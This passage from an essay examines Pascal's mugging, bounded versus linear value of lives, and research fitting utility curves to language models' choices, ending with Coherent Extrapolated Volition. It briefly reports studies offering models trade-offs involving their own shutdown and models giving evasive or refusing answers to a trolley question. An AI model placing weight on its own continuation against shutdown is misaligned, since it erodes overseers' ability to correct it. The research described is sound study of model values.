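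The same thing can happen with finite prizes. Suppose a research project has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of opening up a universe with room for 10¹⁶⁰ lives. If value is linear in the number of lives, that chance is worth 10⁶⁰ lives, a hundred times Bostrom's estimate for the whole reachable universe. One galaxy's share of his 10⁵⁸ lives is about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so using up a galaxy on the project would be worthwhile if that raised its chance of success by more than 5 × 10⁻¹¹³. The civilisation would treat a preserved Earth, the Sun and the galaxies set aside for happy minds as supplies for the research. It would keep people alive and comfortable only as far as that helped the research.

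Fanaticism might make little practical difference today. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that whatever helps humanity survive and flourish for a long time is probably the best way to improve the odds of an infinite prize, because a flourishing civilisation would be better placed to pursue it. But fanaticism would change the reasons for acting. The main reason to prevent climate change, for example, might be that doing so could help people in the far future find a source of infinite value.

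Once a civilisation is secure and has galaxies to divide, the two aims require different choices. It would also have to choose between long shots. Political history gives some idea of the odds in Harris's example of a long shot, lobbying governments to reduce their nuclear arsenals, but there would be no such evidence about rival ways to escape the limits of known physics. If two projects offered the same prize, one with a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the other with a chance of 10⁻¹⁰³, the first would be worth a thousand times as many galaxies, but no practicable experiment could show which was which.

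## Pascal's mugging and the ways to refuse it

Anyone could exploit a fanatic with a large enough promise or threat, without a research project like the one in Dyson's Wager. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 means 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 means 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

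The name refers to Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet at any odds. Nothing in the mugging is infinite, so doubts about infinity don't answer it. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but under a standard way of assigning probabilities, the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. This method halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to describe.

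In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double its contents tomorrow. When Pascal refuses, the mugger offers ten times as much, and then 2,000 times. Pascal replies that the larger the sum, the less likely he is to receive it. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise he made, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days for giving up one, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

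If Pascal made a mistake, it was stating a probability before he knew how much the mugger would promise. The mugger could then promise a reward large enough to make up for the low probability.

### Making large promises less believable

One way to refuse is to lower the probability assigned to the mugger's promise in proportion to its size. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this a leverage penalty and credits the rationale to Robin Hanson. If the fate of N people depends on one person's choice, very few people can be in that position, so the chance that a randomly chosen person is in it is at most about c/N, where c is a small constant. Multiplying that chance by N lives gives an expected benefit of at most about c lives, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

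The problem with this penalty is that no evidence could make the largest claims believable. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky and offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). Someone who applies the penalty must still be certain that he won't save them, because a lifetime of experience can't overcome odds that long. She must also reject any theory of dark energy that implies humanity could have a googolplex of descendants, even if the theory is simple and fits all the data.

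Yudkowsky notes that she might pay anyway. If the torn sky makes the mugger's story a billion times as likely, the expected benefit rises a billionfold, to roughly a billion lives. She would then be responding to the evidence, but she would be paying someone she was still practically certain was lying. Yudkowsky finds this unsatisfactory. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original probability had been wrong. Even so, he knows of no better rule than a leverage penalty combined with the usual penalty for complexity.

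The penalty matters much less at the scale of galaxies. Yudkowsky estimates the prior chance of being one of the roughly 100 billion people whose choices decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ future lifetimes at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes deliver about a million bits a second. Someone can therefore accept the penalty and still believe that people alive now will affect billions of galaxies. If she values each additional life equally, the penalty gives her no reason to refuse a bet with a low chance of success that rests on well-supported physics.

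### Ignoring some possibilities

Another way to refuse is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting* traces the idea to a 1714 proposal by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, and the name to Bradley Monton's 2019 defence of the idea. Under this rule, Pascal could ignore a chance of one in 10 quadrillion whatever the mugger offered.

But someone has to choose the threshold, and *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* (2025) observes that people have said comparatively little about how to choose it on principle. Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on how we describe the risk. A danger with a one in 100 chance of happening this century has about a one in 5 billion chance of happening in any given minute. A civilisation that ignored a one in 10 billion chance of disaster in each of 20 billion galaxies should expect to lose two of them.

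Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further problems with ignoring a possibility. People who do so become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and an equally likely but far worse one. They would also refuse any bet on that possibility, even one that cost a penny and paid a fortune.

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, argues that small probabilities aren't what makes the mugger easy to dismiss. He compares two requests for pocket change:

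- In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension.
- In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time.

Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would walk away from the man but pay the warlord, and he suspects that many people would do the same. Neither expected value nor a probability threshold can explain this difference if the two offers are about equally unlikely to succeed.

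He argues that we may ignore outlandish possibilities, meaning those that could happen only if the world worked in ways we hardly believe it does. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but consistent with our best understanding of the weather, whereas a magic spell that worked would force us to throw out much of what we think we know. When people are seriously divided between two theories of physics, outcomes that fit only one of them don't count as outlandish.

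This explains the pair of cases better than a threshold does, and it stops the mugger from offsetting an unbelievable story with a bigger number. It is less useful against a believable story. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and appeals to the minute chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future. Settling galaxies is also believable, since the spacecraft in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations use no unknown physics. Someone with linear value who ignored only outlandish possibilities would still risk ten billion lives on a tiny chance of filling those galaxies.

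### Putting a ceiling on value

The remaining way to refuse is to deny that any number of lives could make the gamble worthwhile. If value has a ceiling, the expected value of a promise can't exceed that ceiling multiplied by the probability that the promise is kept, however large the promise. In *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty*, Mennen (2017) argues that most people already value lives this way, and that the leverage penalty is a rationalisation.

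Mennen starts with the argument that value is roughly linear for small numbers of lives. Both 1,000 and 10,000 lives are tiny compared with the world's population. Anyone who didn't value the larger number about ten times as much would need a value curve with a sharp bend at exactly the present population. We can tell there is no such bend because a few thousand more or fewer people on the planet wouldn't change how we judge the choice. The argument also applies to birds, and implies that the Georgia shoppers should have valued 20,000 ducks ten times as much as 2,000.

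A smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, even if the whole curve isn't. When a choice affects far more lives than already exist, the argument for linear value no longer applies, and Mennen knows of no other that succeeds. He also thinks people's preferences count against linear value. He imagines a choice between a guaranteed civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² happy people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. If value is linear, the gamble is ten times as good, yet he expects almost everyone to refuse it. Its odds are ordinary, so neither a threshold nor a leverage penalty would explain the refusal.

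One commenter suggests that extinction is bad in itself, beyond the loss of lives. If value is linear, that extra badness would have to be worth more than 10¹⁰¹ lives to make refusal correct. It would also have to grow whenever the populations did, so a fixed penalty for extinction wouldn't be enough.

Another of Mennen's examples is less convincing. He asks whether you would rather live out a normal life or repeat next year over and over, losing your memory of it each time. Most people would choose the normal life even if next year would be better than average. This suggests that a life is worth more than the sum of its years, but the values of separate lives could still add up.

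Defenders of linear value can accept the argument about smooth curves, because it was never their main reason. A commenter on Mennen's essay gives a better reason, that people value experiences for their own sake, whatever is happening elsewhere. This applies to 10¹⁰⁰ people as well as to ten. The commenter would tentatively accept the gamble, and suspects that people who refuse it are comparing the exponents, as if the choice were between 100 and 102.

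Mennen replies in *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* that the value of saving a life sometimes does depend on which other lives exist. Suppose you can save either Alice or Bob, and you learn that a copy of Alice is on her way to a distant planet. That seems a reason to save Bob, who has no copy. The example is persuasive about copies, but it doesn't show that a unique life loses value when strangers are born far away, and a civilisation could make its inhabitants as varied as people are now. On that point the defenders still have the better argument, though it commits them to a gamble most people would consider insane.

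Mennen's follow-up also argues that linear value doesn't even imply that Pascal should pay. For every possible universe in which paying a real wizard saves everyone, there is a more probable one of the same size full of impostors, in which countless copies of Pascal lose their money. There is also a less probable but much larger universe with more real wizards, then a larger one with more impostors, and so on. As Pascal counts more of these universes, the expected value of paying alternates like the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1…, so whether he should pay depends on where he stops counting. If Mennen is right, linear value can determine whether to pay only after someone has limited the possibilities to consider.

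A ceiling removes this problem. Another commenter adds that Savage's theorem, which derives a value function from conditions on rational choice, always produces one with a ceiling. But the theorem doesn't determine how high the ceiling is.

### What each curve would accept

Suppose a civilisation can have 10¹⁰ lives for certain, or take a gamble that gives 10⁵⁴ lives with probability p and leaves a single survivor otherwise. The prize is Newberry's estimate of how many digital lives the reachable universe could support. Someone who values N lives at V(N) should accept if

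p > (V(10¹⁰) − V(1)) / (V(10⁵⁴) − V(1))

The table uses N/(N + K) for saturating value, which reaches half its ceiling when N equals K. The last column shows what happens if someone raises the promise to 10¹⁰⁰ lives.

| How someone values N lives | Accepts 10⁵⁴ lives if p is above | Accepts 10¹⁰⁰ lives if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: N | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Logarithmic: ln N | 0.19 | 0.10 |
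| Saturating: N/(N + K), with K = 10¹² | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Saturating: N/(N + K), with K = 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

Someone with a logarithmic value function is the most cautious person in the table, but her value has no upper bound, so the mugger could still persuade her by promising a large enough payoff, using a number that takes only a few words to name.

Her caution also depends on the curve's shape at small populations. If failure left nobody alive, ln N would be minus infinity and she would refuse unless success were certain. With the earlier logarithmic curve, which is nearly linear up to about a trillion lives, she would accept any chance of success above about one in 10,000.

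The two people with saturating value disagree by a factor of about 100 million, although their curves, like the earlier ones, are almost identical up to ten billion lives. Someone who valued lives linearly but ignored chances below 10⁻¹⁰ would accept this gamble on the same terms as the person whose K is 10²⁰, so choosing a threshold is as hard as choosing K.

A low ceiling on value makes some enormous losses count for almost nothing. With K at 10¹², a civilisation of 10¹⁷ people already has 99.999% of all possible value. If it grew to 10⁵⁴ people, losing all but 10¹⁷ of them would reduce its value by only a thousandth of a percent. To answer Yudkowsky's threat, badness needs a limit as well, so past some point another trillion killings would hardly matter. Anyone who adopts a ceiling also has to accept the drawbacks of denying fanaticism.

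### What could determine K

History gives a rough lower limit on K. The world's population has grown from about a billion in 1800 to about 8 billion now. If K were ten billion, one more life would now add only 37% as much value as it did then, which few people believe. If K were a trillion, it would add about 99% as much, a difference too small to notice. K is therefore probably at least about 100 billion.

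The mugger might supply an upper limit, K, on the number of lives at stake. If $2,000 saves a life, as in Wilkinson's example, $5 is worth one four-hundredth of a life. Someone who gives the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping any promise should refuse only if K is below 25 trillion lives. If K is 10²⁰, the chance is worth up to 10,000 lives and she ought to pay.

But this upper limit depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If she guessed instead that the mugger's magic had one chance in 10³⁰ of being real, K could be as high as 2.5 × 10²⁷, and the smallest chance she should accept in the gamble on 10⁵⁴ lives would fall from about one in 2,500 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

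Her refusal may not show that her values are bounded. Mennen says there is no better test of this, but the test assumes that she maximises the expected value of something, and he concedes that people aren't that consistent. Mowshowitz (2017), in *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky)*, would refuse as a matter of policy, because paying people for naming large numbers encourages more of them to try. He would pay once the sky opened, since an ordinary fraud couldn't do that. Mennen answers that someone who valued 3↑↑↑3 lives linearly would keep paying frauds for the slightest chance of meeting a real wizard. He is right about a perfectly linear valuer, but ordinary people could still be refusing for Mowshowitz's reason.

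A commenter on *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty* suggests that we might instead value each kind of experience only once, so that exact repeats add nothing. Value would then reach its limit when every possible experience had occurred. If a century of life contains about a million bits of experience per second, the number of possible lives has roughly a quadrillion digits. That number is far below 3↑↑↑3, but so far above 10⁵⁴ that value would be practically linear throughout the reachable universe. Mennen objects that there is no sharp line between the same experience and a different one, and would instead discount experiences by similarity. How much to discount similar lives is then as open a question as K was.

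Even knowing K wouldn't settle whether to take the gamble, because on the curve N/(N + K), the ranking of the options can depend on lives that the civilisation can't affect. If K were still a trillion but 10⁶⁰ people already lived beyond the reachable universe, the smallest acceptable chance would fall from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁴⁴, the same as if value rose in proportion to the number of lives.

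## Language models weighing lives

Researchers can fit a value curve to a language model's answers in far more detail than to a person's, because the model will answer tens of thousands of questions. A few questions can't show where the curve bends. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They found that the value a model places on N units of a good, such as lives saved in one country, often rises with the logarithm of N.

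If AI systems ever advise on dividing galaxies, such learned values could affect the result. But no published test seems to have asked models to choose between astronomical numbers of lives. The experiments below involve at most 3 million victims, and differences too small to notice at that scale can become enormous at 10⁴⁰ lives.

### Fitting a curve to forced choices

Each question in *Utility Engineering* described two states of the world and included an instruction to answer only "A" or "B". The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour one letter.

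They then gave each outcome a utility, treated as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give a 50% chance, and a gap of one combined standard deviation gives 84%. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

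To compare goods, the researchers varied the amounts on offer and fitted

U(N) = a ln N + b

where b is the utility of one unit and a is the slope. They dropped any good for which the mean squared error of this fit exceeded 0.05. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, they report that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives were worth the life of one atheist. The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika and several co-authors work, has since applied the method to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

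### How exchange rates change with quantity

"Ten American lives for one Japanese life" sounds like a rate that holds for any number of lives, but the fitted curves imply that it usually changes. Suppose x units of good X are worth as much as y units of good Y, so that

a_X ln x + b_X = a_Y ln y + b_Y

Solving for y and dividing by x gives the exchange rate:

y/x = e^((b_X − b_Y)/a_Y) × x^(a_X/a_Y − 1)

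The first factor is the rate for a single unit of X. The second stays at 1 only if the two slopes are equal. If X's slope is 10% steeper, the second factor is x^0.1, which reaches 10,000 at 10⁴⁰ units. The table shows how much the rate grows relative to the rate for one unit.

| How much steeper X's slope is | 1,000 units | 10¹⁰ units | 10⁴⁰ units | 10⁵⁸ units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07 times | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 3.8 times |
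| 10% | 2 times | 10 times | 10,000 times | 630,000 times |
| 50% | 32 times | 100,000 times | 10²⁰ times | 10²⁹ times |

A bias can reverse as the number of lives grows. Suppose one Japanese life is worth ten American lives, but the slope for American lives is 10% steeper. The two groups are then worth the same at 100 billion lives each. At 10⁴⁰ Japanese lives, each American life is worth about 430 Japanese ones. Correcting the model for the bias found at small numbers would therefore make the bias at 10⁴⁰ worse.

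The slopes would be hard to measure precisely enough to rule this out. Fitted utilities in the study run from about −3 to 3. If saving 1,000 lives instead of one raised utility by 2, a 10% difference in slope would change that increase by only 0.2. A curve could typically miss its data points by 0.22 and still pass the researchers' test. Asking about more amounts would reduce random error, but it wouldn't rule out a slight bend.

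The logarithmic shape is also weaker evidence about value than it looks. Choices between guaranteed outcomes show only how the outcomes rank, so any transformation of the utilities that preserves the ranking fits those choices equally well. If every good has the same slope a, replacing each U with e^(U/a) turns a ln N + b into a constant times N, which is linear. Two agents, one with logarithmic utilities and one with linear utilities, could therefore agree on every exchange rate but accept different gambles.

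The formula's logarithm comes partly from how often a model's answers vary. If a model picks 20 lives over 10 as reliably as 2,000 over 1,000, the fit can assign both pairs the same difference in value. But this consistency may only mean that the model distinguishes numbers by their ratios, as people do.

Gambles can distinguish between these possibilities. Mazeika and colleagues included some, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and found that larger models gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes. This gives the fitted scale some meaning beyond a ranking, but it doesn't show how the models would treat a gamble on 10⁴⁰ lives.

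Their experiment on waiting raises a similar problem about time. Models chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, much better than an exponential one. Suppose a curve of each kind halves a reward's value after five years. After a trillion years, the hyperbolic curve would leave five trillionths of the value, enough to make the 10³⁰-fold gain in computation from a colder universe well worth waiting for. The exponential curve would leave practically nothing. The experiment covered delays of only five years, so it can't establish whether the hyperbolic shape continues for a trillion.

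### Whether the answers form a stable ranking

A utility curve is useful for prediction only if a model's answers are consistent with one another. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best. They had models compare each version with the same 30 statements, 20 times per statement.

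This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one comparison statement. A curve passed if that share never fell as the outcome improved. The table shows the percentage of curves that passed for models tested both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
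| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time on average. The inconsistency appeared when they compared each version with something else.

The test is strict, because one changed answer in 20 can make a curve fail. Most curves rose overall, and a curve that never falls fitted them closely on average. But the test is also lenient in one way, because a flat curve passes, so a model that ignored every improvement would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score of any model, yet only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest share of all 16 configurations.

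The ladders varied the quality of outcomes, and Ajayi and colleagues excluded 92 outcomes that they could strengthen only by increasing a quantity. Their results therefore don't directly test the formula a ln N + b. They are still a reason to check the raw answers behind it, because a logarithmic curve with a positive slope always rises and would hide reversals like the ones they found. Reversals may be less of a problem for lives than for other goods. With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, compared with 39% on those about personal freedom.

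Two other studies found that models responded unevenly to the size of the stakes. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) offered eight models trade-offs involving, for example, shutdown or the loss of computing power. In 23 of 48 combinations of model and topic, choices changed reliably with the intensity of the scenario, but only five combinations showed what the study counts as meaningful coherence. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed from 1:10 to 10:1. Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6 over that range when the dilemma was in text, but the ratio often had less effect on models' choices when the dilemma was shown as an image.

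### Order and wording

Averaging can make unstable answers look stable. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, without letting them reason first. They tested each model on six sets of violations, presenting each pair in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the order changed the model's ranking or whether it had a consistent one. When the researchers averaged all the answers, four of the five models seemed to have a clear ranking of moral principles, but the averaged rankings matched none of those from the individual sets.

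Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders. They argue that always picking "A" indicates indifference, and they show that averaging improves predictions of choices left out of the fit. Averaging is a sensible way to treat indifference, but it means that the fitted curve may predict average behaviour well without describing the answer a model gives when asked a galaxy question once, in one order.

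In other checks on GPT-4o and its smaller version, translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors and changing the option labels all left the ranking of outcomes much the same. But two sets of utilities can be highly correlated even when the slopes for particular goods differ by 10%.

Rewording a question can sometimes change a language model's answer. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave OpenAI models the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling it is morally permissible. Most of the difference came from refusals and evasive answers to the first question, so the model may have had the same moral leaning throughout, but someone relying on it would still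 have received different advice.

The answers also changed over time. Nine days earlier, the same version of GPT-4o had answered yes to the first question 30% of the time. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed the safety filters around the model.

### How responses change with the amount

Models respond much more steeply to an amount when they can compare it with others. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how happy or unhappy they would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. They used the answers to measure how models map amounts onto ratings, not as evidence that models feel anything. They fitted curves in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power, so with an exponent of 1, doubling the money doubles the rating.

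The exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37 when the nine models trained as assistants rated each amount alone. Two of these models also rated the amounts one at a time with their earlier answers visible, and all at once in a list. The table extends their curves far beyond £12 to show how much the curves depend on the format of the question.

| How the two models rated amounts | Exponent | Rating for 60 times the money | Rating for 10⁴⁰ times the money |
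|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.16–0.20 | About 2 times as high | 10⁶ to 10⁸ times |
| With earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 4 to 10 times | 10¹⁴ to 10²² times |
| All together | 0.87–0.98 | 35 to 55 times | 10³⁵ to 10³⁹ times |

The last column follows arithmetically from the rating scale's limit of 50, which may also explain part of the result. A model given the whole list can rate each amount in proportion to the largest. Adding 10⁴⁰ pounds to the list would then make the ratings for everything up to £12 practically zero.

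The curved ratings also did not carry over to choices. When models chose between a gamble and a sure amount, most largely followed expected value. Five of them took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher. So a model can rate £12 only slightly above £0.20 and still choose as though the value of money were nearly linear.

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports that language models donated less as the number of victims grew, the opposite of what the logarithmic formula would suggest. Sixteen models decided how much of a hypothetical $5 to donate, and the average gift fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for 3 million. A logarithmic curve fitted this decline better than a straight line, but it explained only 6% of the variation between answers. Two models, Granite 3.3 and Qwen3-235B, showed no sensitivity to the number of victims.

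A line through the two end points on a logarithmic scale would reach zero at roughly 10²³ victims, but this doesn't show that the models would consider larger disasters unimportant. A gift of $5 buys about the same amount of help whether one person or 3 million people need it, so there is no clear reason for the gift to grow with the number in need. Raiyan treats a rising response as the rational one, but that would follow only if the money could help more people in the larger disaster. The forced choices in *Utility Engineering* are better evidence on this point, because the number in those choices is the amount of good on offer.

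### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A model's choices between outcomes may have little effect on what it does in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to produce essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

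Language models acting as blind judges compared work that models wrote for outcomes they ranked highly with work they wrote for outcomes they ranked low. Work for the highly ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since work they wrote after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time. When success would fund something plainly harmful, their work got worse, winning 40.5% of the time against work with no sponsor.

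This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't act as general goals that a model works harder to achieve. It is less reassuring about AI systems that advise on dividing resources, because giving advice involves choosing between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models picked the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, even when answering open-ended questions.

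### Infinite bets and whole galaxies

The closest thing to a test at unlimited scale uses money instead of lives. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. In the usual version, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite.

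When the models generated answers with some randomness, 26 of them named a finite price, with a median of $10. With no randomness, 25 did, with a median of $20. In the usual version, $10 is the right price for someone who values money linearly up to $512 and places no value on any money beyond that. For $20, the limit is about $524,000. Because doubling the price from $10 to $20 raises the implied limit about a thousandfold, small changes in the answer have an extremely large effect on the limit inferred from it.

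The answers may not reflect a ceiling anyway. According to the study, a low price could come from learned conventions about reasonable numbers, or from a general habit of caution. The game is also famous, so models have probably learned from many discussions of what people would pay.

The AI company Opper published a roundtable in which six language models proposed ways to distribute resources "from the Solar system to the most distant galaxies". GPT-5.6 Sol's proposal reserves 50% of the usable energy for preservation and future options, 25% for equal basic shares, 15% for public goods and 10% for competitive projects. Claude Fable 5's proposal gives every sentient being an equal share and charges a levy on larger holdings. Its answer includes the objection that locking away half of every barren star system forever would sacrifice too much welfare.

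That objection depends on the value curve. Halving a future of 10⁵⁸ lives removes half its value on the linear curve, about 0.7% on the logarithmic curve with k at one trillion, and practically none on the saturating curve. Neither answer gives a way to choose between the curves.

How much each being gets also depends on how its share is measured. Claude Fable 5's answer would give each being a fixed amount of energy per second of its own experience, so that immortal beings couldn't live forever on an early windfall. But a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as another would collect a thousand times as much energy each calendar year. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer allows either calendar time or experienced time, though the two would divide resources very differently.

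One conversation can't establish what any of these models would propose in general. The models also saw each other's answers, and two changed their proposals. DeepSeek V4 Pro first proposed putting a single superintelligence in charge of allocation, then adopted GPT-5.6 Sol's percentages. Claude Fable 5's answer cites the proposals' similarity as support for its own plan, but models trained on much the same text are likely to agree whether or not they are right.

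### Stronger models and the effect of reasoning

It isn't clear that stronger models will have more settled values. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made choices that fitted a utility function better, and that larger models' utilities were more alike. Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4, and the small Llama 3.1 8B, which had no reasoning mode, passed on 60% of curves, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so comparisons by size alone are hard to interpret.

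Even if models converge, the reason matters, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect it is overlapping training data. If several future models all extended the logarithm to 10⁴⁰ lives, they might be reproducing the same accident in that data. Developers could also change the curve deliberately. The same researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. This method depends on citizens having views to match, and for 10⁴⁰ lives the trainers would have to supply the answer themselves.

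A model that can write out its reasoning doesn't have to follow the curve fitted to its one-letter answers. It can calculate an expected value without error and without picturing 10⁴⁰ people. It could also adopt an explicit principle, such as counting every life equally, and apply it even if those answers implied something different.

The experiments suggest that reasoning can greatly change a model's answers, though not always in the same direction. It made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent on the ladders but made GLM-4.5 less consistent. In Himmelreich's study, OpenAI's reasoning models gave steady answers to the trolley problem but not to the footbridge version, in which saving more people requires pushing one person to his death. One of them, o3-mini, approved of pushing him in 2% of its answers to the original wording and in 71% when the question described the situation in full.

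Raiyan found that asking the models to reason step by step nearly tripled their preference for a named victim over a large group described by statistics. The preference disappeared only when the prompt included an instruction to reason about lives saved per dollar and the greatest total welfare. That instruction favours counting every life equally, which is what is disputed at astronomical scale. Because the experiment compared named victims with statistical ones, it doesn't show that the same instruction would reverse the fall in gifts as the number of victims grows.

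A reasoning model asked about a gamble over 10⁴⁰ lives might therefore depart from its fitted curve and still give an answer that depends on the prompt. The text it learned from contains arguments for valuing lives linearly, for capping their total value and for refusing to rank such gambles. A better test would offer the same gamble at 10, 10¹⁰ and 10⁴⁰ lives, in several wordings, with reasoning on and off. Stable answers would show that a model has a consistent policy for large numbers, though not that human values support it.

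## Asking what humanity would want after reflection

People might be able to settle questions about 10⁴⁰ lives if they had far more time, knowledge and good arguments than anyone has now. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggests building a powerful AI system that predicts what humanity would want under those conditions and acts on the prediction. Nobody would then have to choose between value curves today, because the system would use the galaxies as it predicts a wiser humanity would want.

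### How the procedure works

Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. The AI system would make much larger corrections of this kind by predicting what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together for longer. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the system would leave the murder out of his volition.

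Some predictions would be shakier than others. The table lists Yudkowsky's three rough measures of this, with an example of each involving galaxies.

| Measure | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The prediction varies with chance or unknown details | Someone ends up wanting many minds or few, depending on which argument she hears first |
| Muddle | The wishes contradict each other | She would resent a ban on selling galaxies, and would also resent the inequality if people sold them |
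| Distance | The person as she is now would find the result hard to understand | She would want galaxies for an activity she has no concept of |

The system would act where many people's volitions agree and few strongly disagree. It would consider how strong and clear wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity could block a weak, confused wish of 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than steering humanity towards one particular future. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill their lives with them. If the predictions were too chaotic, the system should leave the question open or shut down safely instead of guessing.

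While finishing the paper, he changed his mind about the rules on agreement and decided they might not belong in the first version, because they could make that version too hard to replace. He intends the procedure only as a first step, which might end with humanity choosing a legislature, a different AI system or some other arrangement.

Leaving questions about galaxies open would sacrifice little at first. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would put about three million galaxies out of reach, or 0.015% of the total. But the waiting has to end at some point, and the procedure will then give a definite answer only if the predictions agree.

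Yudkowsky thinks different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standards, and he is content with that as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. This is harder to accept if people at one endpoint would see another endpoint's use of 20 billion galaxies as an almost total waste.

### Whether abundance would make people generous

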